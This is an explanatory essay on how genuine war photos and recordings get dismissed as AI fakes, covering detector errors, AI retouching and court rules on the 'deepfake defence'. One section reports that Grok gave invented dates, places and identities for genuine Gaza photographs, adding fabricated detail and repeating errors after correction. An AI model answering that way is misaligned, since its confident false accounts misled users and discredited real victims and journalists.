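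The company later changed its result to "inconclusive", blaming compression and the edits that hid identifying details, and said it had refined the detector. When journalists tested the picture with AI or Not for DW's *AI fakes in Israel's war against Hamas* (2023), the tool no longer flagged it. Anyone who repeated Hinkle's test that November would probably have got a different result, but the screenshot still showed the original one.

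The corrections came quickly. Atienza (2023), in *Post Falsely Claim Image Of Burned Israeli Child Are AI Generated*, rejected the AI claim on 16 October. Poynter (2023) reported that a community note on X had also wrongly called the picture AI-generated before the note disappeared. No figures show how many people saw a correction, but the Times found that the doubts were already widespread by the time specialists weighed in. Farid thought the photograph was real, but he couldn't say what it showed or when it was taken.

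### Real pictures that AI has retouched

Detectors have improved since 2023, but they still make this mistake. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested five of them on 15 genuine photographs of the war between the United States and Iran, from sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that the detectors judged a genuine photograph to be AI-generated in 10 of 75 tests (13%). The testers also had ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok make two altered versions of each photograph, one with better lighting and a blurred background, and another with a changed meaning, for example with smoke added over a nuclear site.

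| Detector | Genuine photographs flagged | Lightly retouched versions flagged | Versions with a changed meaning flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's last result both as nine images out of 15 and as 73%, which don't agree.)

Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the companies, but the effect of retouching is large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that editing has changed a picture's meaning. A flag from AI or Not raises that chance to about 79% if the only other possibility is an untouched photograph, but only to 22% if it is a photograph brightened with AI. ScamAI flagged more of the harmless edits than the harmful ones. Its co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that the software classifies any real image with an AI filter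 as manipulated.

While fact-checkers were confirming that Netanyahu's café video was genuine, users who believed he was dead posted a Hive result rating it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit, which had slightly blurred the background, probably caused the result. Hive was one of the two detectors that flagged none of the genuine photographs in the audit, so even a detector with a good record can produce a false result that people use to discredit a genuine recording.

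Retouching can also discredit a recording without any detector. In late December 2025, somebody in a tall building in Tehran filmed a protester sitting down in front of armed security forces on motorcycles. The video was genuine but blurry, and somebody used generative AI to clean up a still from it, which merged two of the officers into one. Mahsa Alimardani, who works on AI and human rights at WITNESS, said in On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses* that an Israeli government account in Persian shared the altered still, and the whole scene was then dismissed as an Israeli conspiracy. The denials were based on the enhanced still, and Alimardani mentions no detector result. Misbar (2026), a fact-checking site, found similar damage in another protest picture from the Israeli Foreign Ministry's Persian account, in which the protesters' hands had merged with their bodies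 and one foot was missing.

Retouching did similar harm in April 2026, when President Trump posted a collage of eight Iranian women and asked Iran not to harm them. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) explains that the photographs were real but that somebody had smoothed them, apparently with AI. Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news", objecting to the claim that the women were about to be executed, but a Tehran court had sentenced one of them, Bita Hemmati, to death that month. Iran's embassy in South Africa then mocked the collage by posting AI-generated pictures of eight women who don't exist, with a caption thanking ChatGPT. The joke works only if people treat retouched photographs of real prisoners as equivalent to pictures of invented people.

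### A correct result about a different picture

A check that correctly identifies a fake can still help people deny a genuine image. After Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, an AI-generated picture of hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue spread widely. According to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026), government supporters then used the exposed fake to cast doubt on a real photograph of a young woman mourning in the courtyard of the same morgue, at Kahrizak.

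France 24's journalists worked out where the woman had been standing by matching a wall behind her with the same wall in two videos, and a white building with a satellite image. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) separately verified three more videos from the morgue. Iranian state television had meanwhile broadcast a report, "An Autopsy of a Lie", to explain away the serial numbers on the body bags. ASL19's *Factnameh Confirms At Least 950 Bodies in Just Two Days* (2026) reports that the Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh nevertheless confirmed at least 950 bodies in two days.

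The same thing happened in reverse during the war that followed, when Iranian state outlets illustrated real deaths with fake pictures. Alimardani told PolitiFact that identifying those fakes "now provides ammunition for people denying the actual bombing occurred". Fact-checkers still need to expose fakes, but they can publish genuine pictures of the same event alongside them, which leaves less room to infer that the event never happened.

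### Forensic evidence made to order

On 1 March 2026 Erfan Kouchari, a photographer for a state-affiliated Iranian news agency, photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. The Telegraph and The Guardian published the pictures. A user on X who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of them, along with outputs from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the photographs were "very likely all AI-generated". Two specialists examined the heatmaps for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026). Nikos Sarris noted that detectors of AI-generated images usually judge a picture as a whole, and that these maps didn't pick out any meaningful flaw. İlke Demir thought AI had made the heatmaps themselves, partly because their legend read "Low / High / Map".

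Kouchari posted the unedited and edited versions of his pictures side by side. The edited versions were heavily processed but showed the same people in the same positions. The post got 615 likes before he deleted it. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had taken pictures at the same place seconds later from another position, and those pictures are better evidence than either man's word. The doubters did have some reason for suspicion, because DW found that manipulated pictures of the war had reached newsrooms through Abaca, an agency that also distributed Kouchari's.

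A week later an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute attacked a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, a real technique that resaves a picture and maps how much each part changes, because edited areas may change differently from the rest. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, so the map mostly reflected the screenshot's compression. It also posted a "normal map", a tool from 3D graphics that turns changes in brightness into colours and can't detect AI. The thread had more than 600,000 views. The Times replied that the analysis misrepresented how compression works, but anlen and Alimardani write that the reply reached a far smaller audience.

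Comparison with an original is usually the best defence of a genuine recording, but it can be staged. During the December protests, an account claiming to belong to an exiled opposition group posted a video as evidence that someone had dubbed chants for Iran's former monarchy over protest footage. Alimardani concluded that the account had created both the manipulation and the accusation, and that the original chants were real. Pro-government accounts quickly spread the accusation.

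Most of the detailed work on the Iranian cases comes from Alimardani and her colleagues at WITNESS, which campaigns for better safeguards. They document well what happened to particular pictures, but they chose which cases to study, so their work can't show how common the tactic is.

### Gaza photographs placed in Yemen and Iraq

A chatbot can discredit a genuine photograph without calling it AI-made, by giving the wrong date and place. In late July 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders posted two pictures of a malnourished child after Netanyahu denied that there was starvation in Gaza. When a user asked Grok what year they were from, it said they were taken in Yemen in 2016. AAP's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* established that they were taken in Gaza in July 2025.

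Grok made the same kind of mistake about a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza City. Associated Press photographer Abdel Kareem Hana took the picture on 26 July 2025, but Grok attributed it to a Reuters photographer in Iraq in 2014 and added an exact date and a story about a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* reports that users cited this answer as evidence. Grok corrected itself after other users objected, but repeated the error elsewhere.

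In August, Grok misidentified nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in a genuine AFP picture as Amal Hussain, a Yemeni child who died in 2018 (Samaa TV gives both names). Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the picture, was then accused of spreading disinformation, according to *Grok image checks mislocate photos* (2025), an AFP story in the *Bangkok Post*. An earlier error about another AFP photograph had led users to make accusations against the newspaper *Libération*.

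These errors were easy to find because the photographers worked for agencies that keep dated originals. A bystander's picture wouldn't have had that protection. A detector that gives a false positive has still measured something in the file, however badly, but Grok seems to have given a name, a place and a date with no evidence of where these pictures came from. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in AI ethics, told AFP that finding a photograph's origin is outside a chatbot's proper role, as Digital Journal reported.

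Grok isn't the only chatbot with this problem. In a trial of several chatbots, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months, some of which made fakes look real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving the wrong answer.

A chatbot can still be unreliable when it has a proper detection tool built in. Gemini can check a file for Google's SynthID watermark, which should be much stronger evidence than a chatbot's opinion. But The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers about a doctored picture that the White House had posted, and Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini seemed to mix up its results for the same video within a single chat. In October Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five politicians' images as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this, though they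 had an interest in doing so, and Full Fact calls the images only "apparently real". Google updated the tool after the investigation. Still, the episode suggests that a reported watermark shouldn't be treated as nearly conclusive, because the software that reports the result can fail even if the watermark itself is sound.

### When the accused has the report

A politician may want to answer a damaging clip with a forensic report, but the case of John Waldron, a Democratic legislator in Oklahoma, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to weigh one. Waldron was running for state party chair. On 27 June 2025, the day before the party's convention, an anonymous mass text sent about 100 party members audio of what seemed to be his voice. The Lost Ogle's *Robo Fail* (2025) describes the clip as racially insensitive remarks about two prominent Black Democrats.

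The Black Wall Street Times (2025), a Tulsa news outlet, first reported the clip as a leak and then declared it fake. It ran the audio through a Resemble.ai detector, which classified the voice as AI-generated with high confidence, and its staff compared the waveform with those of two other clips. The outlet's *Retraction* also cites an independent forensic analysis. Waldron, who won the post, has said that forensic analysts confirmed the clip was fake.

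He may well be right, and nobody seems to have produced evidence that the clip is genuine, but the published evidence doesn't settle the question. Resemble.ai claims an accuracy of more than 90%. If its detector is right 90% of the time about both real and fake voices, a flag raises the probability that a clip is fake from 20% to 69%, or from 50% to 90%. The higher starting point seems fairer for an anonymous clip sent the day before a convention, though somebody leaking a genuine recording might have picked the same day. Because the sender is anonymous, there is also nobody to ask for the original file. One of those who vouched for Waldron, a contributor to The Black Wall Street Times who found the voice unnatural, was also his former student.

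A report from the accused is generally weaker evidence than the same report from a stranger, even if the laboratory is honest. The accused decides whether to release it and may be withholding others, which weakens a single flag in the way calculated earlier for repeated testing. The accused also chooses which copy to submit. Cleaning up a noisy recording first, perhaps innocently, can make a detector flag real speech, as happened in the tests on speech-enhancement software. If the laboratory needs samples of the person's real voice, the accused may supply those as well.

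The accused and the analysts could fix most of these problems. The accused could let an opponent or a newsroom choose the laboratory, send the earliest available copy, and agree in advance to publish the result, whatever it is. The analysts could take voice samples from public speeches, as the Naples researchers did with the Tamil Nadu minister. A report produced this way would be good evidence, while a percentage read out by a spokesman without the file or the method is hardly better evidence than the denial itself.

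### Would the deniers have managed without tools?

Many people deny genuine recordings without using any tool. Alimardani and Rigot collect several examples in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026). After a strike on a school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts immediately labelled it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed the photograph was genuine. Bluesky users accused Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money in Gaza, of being AI-generated because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled. In January 2026, a representative of Iran's supreme leader called protest footage and slogans AI-made, according to Iran International's *Khamenei’s representative says protest videos and chants are AI-made* (2026). People also began denying the burned-body photograph before Hinkle posted his screenshot.

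The tools didn't create the wish to deny, and in some cases they probably added little. The people who shared the Niloofar Square heatmaps already distrusted Iranian state media, and anlen and Alimardani think the heatmaps only had to confirm that suspicion. Those who shared Hive's result had already decided that Netanyahu was dead. If Hive had cleared the video, they could still have cited the coffee and the ring as signs of a fake.

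This is harder to say of the burned-body photograph, because a bare accusation might also have reached 21 million views, given Hinkle's large following and the inflammatory subject. But the screenshot gave people who hadn't already taken a side a reason to doubt the picture. The Dutch experiment with an invented fact-check of Frans Timmermans's video suggests a similar effect. It didn't compare the fact-check with a plain denial, though, and no published study seems to have measured whether denials spread further with a test result attached.

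The Gaza photographs are the clearest case of a tool adding to a denial. People could call the pictures propaganda without Grok, but the specific claims about Yemen and Iraq rested on its answers. The user who asked Grok about Sanders's post asked only what year the pictures were from. Someone asking that in good faith had no denial to support before reading Grok's answer.

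## How do courts treat the claim that genuine evidence is a deepfake?

People on X could argue indefinitely about whether the video of Netanyahu's coffee was genuine, but in a trial somebody has to decide, and the judge can demand evidence, stop an argument or dismiss a case. Lawyers call the claim that AI fabricated the other side's recording the "deepfake defence". American judges have mostly rejected this defence when the litigant offered no evidence for it. Those decisions have usually depended on whether a witness recognised a voice, a room or a hand, and have rarely involved detectors or content credentials.

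### What a court requires

A party offering an exhibit must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. For a recording, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied, requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. One witness is often enough, such as someone who saw the events or knows the speaker's voice. The party can also point to distinctive features of the recording or show that the system that made it works accurately.

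When a party claims that a recording is a deepfake, the judge asks only whether reasonable jurors could find it genuine. This is a lower standard than for most questions about admitting evidence, such as whether an expert's method is reliable, where the party must show the judge that the answer is more likely yes than no. A judge who suspects a fake should normally still let the jury see the recording if reasonable jurors could disagree. The jury then decides whether it is genuine and how much it proves, so a litigant who fails to keep a recording out can make the same argument again to the jury.

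That second chance helps criminal defendants most. Suppose jurors think there is a 20% chance that a recording is fake. In a civil case they would probably treat it as genuine, because they only have to decide what is more likely. In a criminal case that rests almost entirely on the recording, the same 20% could be a reasonable doubt, although courts don't define reasonable doubt as a percentage.

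Judges can limit what jurors hear about deepfakes in general. The agenda book for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, gives two examples. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge threw out a judgment for the defendant because its lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Politicians seldom face a similar penalty for saying the same thing on television.

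### Early attempts

In *Huang v. Tesla*, the family of an Apple engineer killed in a Tesla running on Autopilot wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about his recorded statements on the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't recall the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of deepfakes, but they didn't identify any recording as fake. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling", since any famous person could use it to disown public statements, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for a limited time.

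Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His lawyer suggested to the jury that some of the images might be deepfakes. Reffitt's son testified for the prosecution, and the jury convicted Reffitt on every count in March 2022. A general suggestion of fakery does little when the recordings fit the other evidence, so a case that depends on one video is a better test of the deepfake defense.

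### Recognising a room

A woman in Iowa received a video of somebody sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and she identified Max Amyda from a distinctive tattoo on the abuser's hand. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that police never recovered the device that made the video or established the file's history.

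Amyda's lawyer argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how they were recorded. He also relied on the best-evidence rule, which generally lets a party use a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. He cited well-known deepfakes to raise that question, but had no evidence that anybody had manipulated this video. The judge admitted it and the jury convicted Amyda.

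The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026. LexBlog's *Nyemaster Goode* page, a law firm's notes on Iowa appeals, reports that Justice Mansfield, who is also a liaison member of the federal evidence committee, wrote the unanimous decision. The court held that the woman's detailed testimony was enough and that speculation about AI did not raise a genuine question. This fits the usual reading of Iowa's rule, under which the burden is "not high" (Hruska 2026, *Drake Law Review*).

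The woman had been asleep, so she could confirm the place and the people but not the events. In theory, someone with real footage of her bedroom and Amyda's hand could have made a fake in which she would have recognised both just as readily. But few people would have had that footage, and Amyda gave the court no reason to think any of them had used it.

Eight months earlier, New York's highest court had reached the opposite result on similar evidence. The FBI had searched the computer of a Syracuse man suspected of trading child abuse images. He told an agent that he had hacked into a family's security camera in 2019. Three clips he had saved appeared to show a mother's boyfriend abusing her 14-year-old daughter. Erie County brought a child protection case accusing the mother of failing to protect the girl, and the clips were its only evidence of the abuse. The mother identified the boyfriend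 and daughter in screenshots, and an investigator testified that the living room matched. The FBI agent said he had noticed no signs of tampering.

The court held, by four votes to three, that this was not enough. Wilson (2026) wrote for the majority in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* that the hacker had never testified, was facing prosecution, and had cut the clips from a longer feed that nobody recovered. About two and a half years had passed before the FBI found the clips. Nobody had asked the agent whether he had examined them for tampering or knew how to. In a 1999 shop robbery case, the court had ruled that a police officer's recognition of the premises did not authenticate a video. Wilson added that deepfakes had made this method of authentication "more suspect", because most fabricated videos start from real footage of people and places.

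The dissenting judges pointed out that nobody had said "deepfake" in the original hearing. The mother's lawyer had said only that the videos might be "heavily altered", and the theory that somebody had fabricated the abuse first appeared on appeal. A forger would have needed to include objects that police later found in a locked bedroom with no camera. In one clip the boyfriend asks the girl about a recent injection, and the county proved that she had received two vaccinations shortly before the date stamped on the clip. Judge Singas argued that no software available in 2019 or 2022 could have produced such videos.

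Wilson answered that the likelihood of alteration was irrelevant because the county had to show that the videos were reliable and had not done so. The majority also noted that the county had made no recorded effort to get a statement from the hacker, who had talked to the FBI voluntarily. It did not say that the videos were fake or that matching details can never help.

The details the dissenters cite make it very unlikely that the abuse was fabricated. The majority's concern about the chain of custody is reasonable, but its remark about deepfakes applies to any recording whose setting a witness recognises, including the one in Iowa. Judge Singas cited decisions pointing the other way, including *Mooney v. State* (2024), in which Maryland's highest court discussed deepfakes and held that the party offering a video need not rule out every possibility that it isn't genuine. Some lawyers have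 noticed that the New York ruling makes recordings easier to challenge. *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards* (Daley, 2026) quotes defence attorneys who call the ruling a "clarion call" for verification and say it requires a change in tactics.

Nobody can test the New York clips now to settle the matter, because Family Court ordered them destroyed in August 2024, a month after the mother asked for permission to appeal.

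### Who pays for the check

Federal judges have dealt with the defence in several ways, as three cases from 2026 show:

| Case | Disputed recording | Support for the claim that it was fake | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Burnley v. Valentin* (Virginia) | Phone call, in a dispute over a settlement | The defendant's denial | Held a hearing and accepted a witness who knew the defendant's voice |
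| *DeMissie v. Ford* (Nevada) | Casino and police footage of a scuffle | A jolt of 2.44 seconds in the casino's video | Watched the footage and rejected the claim |
| *United States v. Martinez* (California) | Wiretaps | The defendant's assertion | Refused an inspection of the equipment and left the argument for the jury |

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, finds something to criticise in each. A good clone can fool a witness who knows the voice, so familiarity proves less than it used to. (Comparing the recording with a clone, as experts did in the Claure case, would be a stricter test.) In *Martinez*, the judge's ruling could let an unsupported accusation of fakery reach the jury.

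In *DeMissie*, even a weak claim took a lot of work to answer. The plaintiff said that somebody had inserted words he never spoke into the footage. The police department's systems administrator swore that the department cannot add audio or video to its recordings, and the casino's owner produced a report from a forensic analyst who vouched for the files "to a high degree of professional certainty". The plaintiff offered no rebuttal. Because he was accusing the other side of tampering with evidence, he had to prove that tampering was more likely than not, so the case doesn't show how he would have fared under the looser test of Rule 901.

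American litigants usually pay for their own experts. A casino company can afford a forensic report, but a county agency with hundreds of child protection cases may not be able to. Judge Troutman's dissent in the New York case cited a 2020 law review article in which Riana Pfefferkorn estimated that only a handful of people were qualified to testify about deepfakes and said they could charge "top dollar". WITNESS has since drawn on more experts than that, but they can't attend every family court hearing.

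The burden can also fall on the accused. Judge Singas imagined a case in which a defendant has a video that proves an alibi, but the prosecution dismisses it as a deepfake. If the court then insisted on more proof, the defendant would have to pay an expert or testify about the video, which means giving up the right to remain silent. A federal defendant who can't afford an expert can ask the court to fund one, but the judge has to agree that the expert is necessary.

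If a court requires an expert whenever someone claims a recording is a deepfake, a litigant can defeat genuine evidence without persuading anyone that it is fake. The other side may settle or drop the recording because proving it is genuine would cost more than the case is worth. Better tools would lower that cost, but only if judges accept their results and someone can explain them, and a percentage from a website meets neither condition.

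Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner whose article the committee reproduced, recommends examining the phone or camera itself rather than relying on detection software. A genuine picture is stored among thousands of others, with sequential file names, matching time stamps and system records of which program created it. Daniel says this is the only method he has found consistently reliable when people seriously dispute a recording, though he accepts that someone could photograph a fake on a screen. He also says the great majority of photographs submitted as evidence carry no provenance data. Examiners can't use his method without the device, which police in Iowa never found. In New York, police had seized the boyfriend's computers and cameras, but the county offered no evidence from them.

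### Fakes that did reach a court

Judges can't dismiss every deepfake claim, because litigants do submit fabricated recordings. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos in which a witness seemed to support their case. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness spoke in a monotone, showed little expression and moved her mouth out of time with the words. Her accent, gestures and rhythm of speech were also quite different from those in a genuine video of her in another exhibit. In still pictures, the plaintiffs had pasted a man in colour onto a black-and-white scene from a doorbell camera. The metadata for one video listed an iPhone 6 as its source, but the plaintiffs' account required features that only an iPhone 15 or later has.

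The judge dismissed the whole case in 2025 as a punishment, which should deter some people. But Capra calls the videos some of the worst deepfakes ever, and the judge wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine the plaintiffs' other suspicious exhibits. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) quotes Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator who worries about what will happen when fakes no longer contain such obvious signs.

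In Texas, a confidential informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why in the public file. The story came out in open court on 21 January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, learned of the case from a judge's survey response.

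Their account doesn't say how the informant made the material. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, notes that nobody has established that AI was involved, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed the fabrication. The material may have been an ordinary forgery. The case still shows that such evidence can lead to criminal charges before a judge rules on whether it is genuine.

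Cases like these make the deepfake defence more credible even when the evidence is genuine. A lawyer whose client is on a genuine recording can truthfully say that federal prosecutors have relied on a fabricated one. Under the existing rules, a judge can stop that argument if nothing links it to the recording in dispute, but the judge in *Martinez* was willing to let the jury hear a similar argument.

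### What the judges' survey counted

The Federal Judicial Center conducted the survey in January 2026 at the committee's request. It invited all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, along with the judges of two specialised courts, and received 931 replies, a response rate of 45%. Only 15 judges said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording in their court as a deepfake. Ten of them recalled one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one recalled two, and four recalled three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most of the 15 said the challenge arose in a civil case.

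Of the judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge and answered the question, 82% said they would want some initial showing from the challenger before looking into it. They most often mentioned modest evidence, such as a sworn statement, or a reason for doubt that went beyond speculation. Only 3% of those who described a standard would require an expert. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes that a bare objection will fail in most federal courtrooms. The answers of judges with experience give that conclusion less support, since eight said they had required an initial showing and nine said they had not. Two of these 17 had skipped the question about whether they had ever seen a challenge.

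Experience also seems to affect whether judges want new rules, though the numbers are very small. Among judges who had never seen a challenge, 55% wanted to amend the rules on authenticity, compared with 5 of the 15 who had seen one. The committee has been working on a draft Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes and a draft Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence.

The survey is a poor measure of how often people falsely call genuine recordings fake. The researchers asked judges whether litigants had raised challenges, not whether the recordings turned out to be genuine, so the results don't separate honest objections to fakes from dishonest objections to real videos. They also leave out fakes that nobody questioned. Some disputes also leave no written trace. Four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find their cases, and one of those files contained no sign of a dispute over evidence.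 Another case concerned a zoomed-in clip, which isn't the kind of manipulation the committee had in mind. In a third, the expert report alleging manipulation arrived too late, so the court never decided whether the video was genuine.

The survey did not cover state courts, although *Amyda*, *Mendones* and the New York case all came from them. State courts also handle most family disputes, in which the parties often have many pictures and recordings of each other but little money for experts. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who told Law.com that family cases had become a hotbed for fabricated images.

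Canada's reported cases have a similar gap. Hazlett told Mach that credible evidence has been attacked as a deepfake in only a few cases, most of them criminal. As of late October 2026, no Canadian civil court had published a ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence. Hazlett warns against taking comfort from this, since a successful deepfake goes undetected.

Canadian law also makes it fairly easy to admit a recording. The Canada Evidence Act presumes that electronic evidence is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly at the time. Kelly Friedman, another Canadian litigator, told Mach that many deepfakes could meet this test, because a phone stores a fake picture just as reliably as a real one. Friedman said the court first asks whether the item is technically a photograph, then decides how much weight to give it. Someone who wants to deny a genuine picture would therefore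 usually have to argue that it deserves little weight, and could do so without showing that anything was wrong with it.

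## Should courts change their rules on disputed recordings?

Unlike Canadians, Americans who call a recording a deepfake may one day have to show that something is wrong with it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted such a requirement, Rule 901(c), but after three years of work on deepfakes it still hasn't published the draft for comment. The rule would let judges ignore a bare accusation of fakery. It would also make a genuine recording harder to admit once the accuser has some evidence, and a detector's false positive might count as such evidence.

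### What the draft would require

Capra set out the latest version on 15 September 2026, and Brinsa describes it as a working draft that the committee has not approved. It applies when a party claims that generative AI fabricated an exhibit "in whole or in part". The challenger must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", which means the judge need only decide that a reasonable person could think the exhibit is fake. If the challenger does this, the party offering the exhibit must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise, the ordinary rule applies.

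That second requirement is a big change, because today one witness who recognises a voice is often enough. The proposed rule's explanatory note says that a witness's testimony will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, since a good fake can fool someone who knows the person or the place. Challengers would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court excused them. Even if the judge admitted a recording, the challenger could still tell jurors it was fake.

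Capra has proposed that the note list eight kinds of facts that could support a challenge. Many of them would also be true of a genuine phone video that somebody had forwarded through a messaging app:

| Proposed ground for a challenge | Would a genuine forwarded video show it? |
|---|---|
| Missing or odd metadata | Usually, because the app strips it |
| Inconsistent timestamps | Sometimes, because the copy is newer than the event |
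| Unexplained edits or compression marks | Compression marks, yes |
| A copy offered without the original file | Yes, if the phone is gone |
| Gaps in custody that gave somebody a chance to tamper | Usually |
| Faults in the sound or its timing | Sometimes |
| Known use of generative AI by the party offering it | Yes, for a great many people |
| Independent evidence that contradicts it | No, unless that evidence is wrong |

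By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight describe something a person could see or hear in the recording. The others concern the file's documentation and outside circumstances. Much of the documentation is weak evidence, like a missing credential, because forwarding strips metadata from genuine and fake files alike. Contradictory evidence is much stronger. If hotel records put the person in another city that night, a judge can see the problem without an expert.

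The words "in whole or in part" could also cause trouble. The law professor Rebecca Delfino persuaded the committee to limit the rule to generative AI, so that nobody could challenge a security video merely because ordinary software had sharpened it. But people now use generative tools for this too. If someone brightens a dim clip with one, a challenger can accurately claim that AI made part of it, even if the event happened exactly as shown.

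### One genuine video under both rules

Suppose a passer-by films a security guard hitting a customer in a shop. She sends the video to a friend through a messaging app and later loses her phone. The customer sues the shop and offers the friend's copy as evidence. The passer-by testifies that she filmed it, and the shop's lawyer says AI generated the video.

| What the shop presents | Present Rule 901 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
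|---|---|---|
| Only the claim that AI made the video | The judge admits it on the passer-by's testimony | The same, with no inquiry into fakery |
| The claim and a detector's flag | The judge admits it, and any dispute about the flag goes to the jury | If the flag is sufficient, the customer must prove authenticity, ordinarily with more than testimony |

Whether a flag should be sufficient depends on the detector. If 20% of contested recordings are fake, a flag from the detector assumed earlier, which is wrong 5% of the time, makes this video 83% likely to be fake, and a reasonable person could find that it was fabricated. A flag from the average conventional detector in Yu and colleagues' test of circulating images would raise the chance to only about 38%. The shop's lawyer may also have tried ten detectors and submitted only the one result that flagged the video. The public can't make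 a politician disclose other results, but a judge can ask the lawyer for them before deciding whether the flag justifies an inquiry.

If the judge accepts a flag from the better detector, the customer starts at odds of nearly five to one that the video is fake, a probability of 83%. The best tool in Yu and colleagues' test cleared genuine photographs only 2.5 times as often as fakes, so even a clearance from that tool would lower the probability only to about 66%. Because detectors miss so many fakes, their results can help the challenger much more than the person with a genuine recording.

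A second video shot from another angle would help the customer more. If such a video is ten times as likely to turn up when the event was real, the chance that the first video is fake drops to about 32%, and the judge should let the jury see it. If nobody else was filming, the judge might keep a genuine video from the jury.

The passer-by's testimony ought to prevent that. A cloned voice can fool a person who knows the speaker, but it cannot give a bystander the memory of filming a guard hitting someone. For her account to be false, she would have to be lying or badly confused. The draft note gives the same warning about any witness with knowledge, but the word "ordinarily" lets judges treat the person who filmed an event differently from the person who recognises a voice. The note would be better if it directed them to do so.

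### Could a detector's result be evidence itself?

Federal Rule 104(a) frees judges from most evidence rules when they decide whether to admit something. A judge weighing the shop video could therefore consider a detector's report that the jury would never see. The draft doesn't settle whether an untested screenshot would count toward the challenger's first showing. None of Capra's eight grounds mentions a detector, although a lawyer might present a score as "independent evidence".

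A party that wants to show a jury an AI detector's result would normally call an expert under Rule 702. The party must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's opinion rests on sufficient data and reliably applies a reliable method to the case. An expert who only read out "98% likely AI" from a website would not meet that standard.

Some machine output reaches juries without expert testimony. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate it by showing that the system produces accurate results. Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender service in Idaho, told the committee in January 2026 that prosecutors introduce such output through police officers and case agents who didn't design or test the software and can't explain it. She added that authenticating the output shows only that the system produced it, not that its conclusion is right.

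Draft Rule 707 would require a machine's conclusion to meet Rule 702's reliability tests whenever a human expert's equivalent opinion would have to. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave the example of software that interprets DNA samples, and the rule seems to apply equally well to a detector's verdict on a video. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses Professor Edward Imwinkelried's proposal to go further and abolish that rule.

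A detector's developers often can't say why it flagged a clip, but that wouldn't necessarily make its results inadmissible. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) suggests that a party could overcome the problem by showing how the machine was trained and using validation studies to establish a low error rate.

A study of a detector would need to measure false positives and missed fakes separately, on files like the disputed one. Results on studio photographs are weak evidence of how a detector performs on compressed phone video. If a detector flags none of 60 suitable genuine clips, the study can rule out a false positive rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clips, again with none flagged. The developer would also have to preserve the version used, because a company may retrain its detector between the test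 and the trial. AI or Not, for example, refined its software after the dispute over the burned-body photograph.

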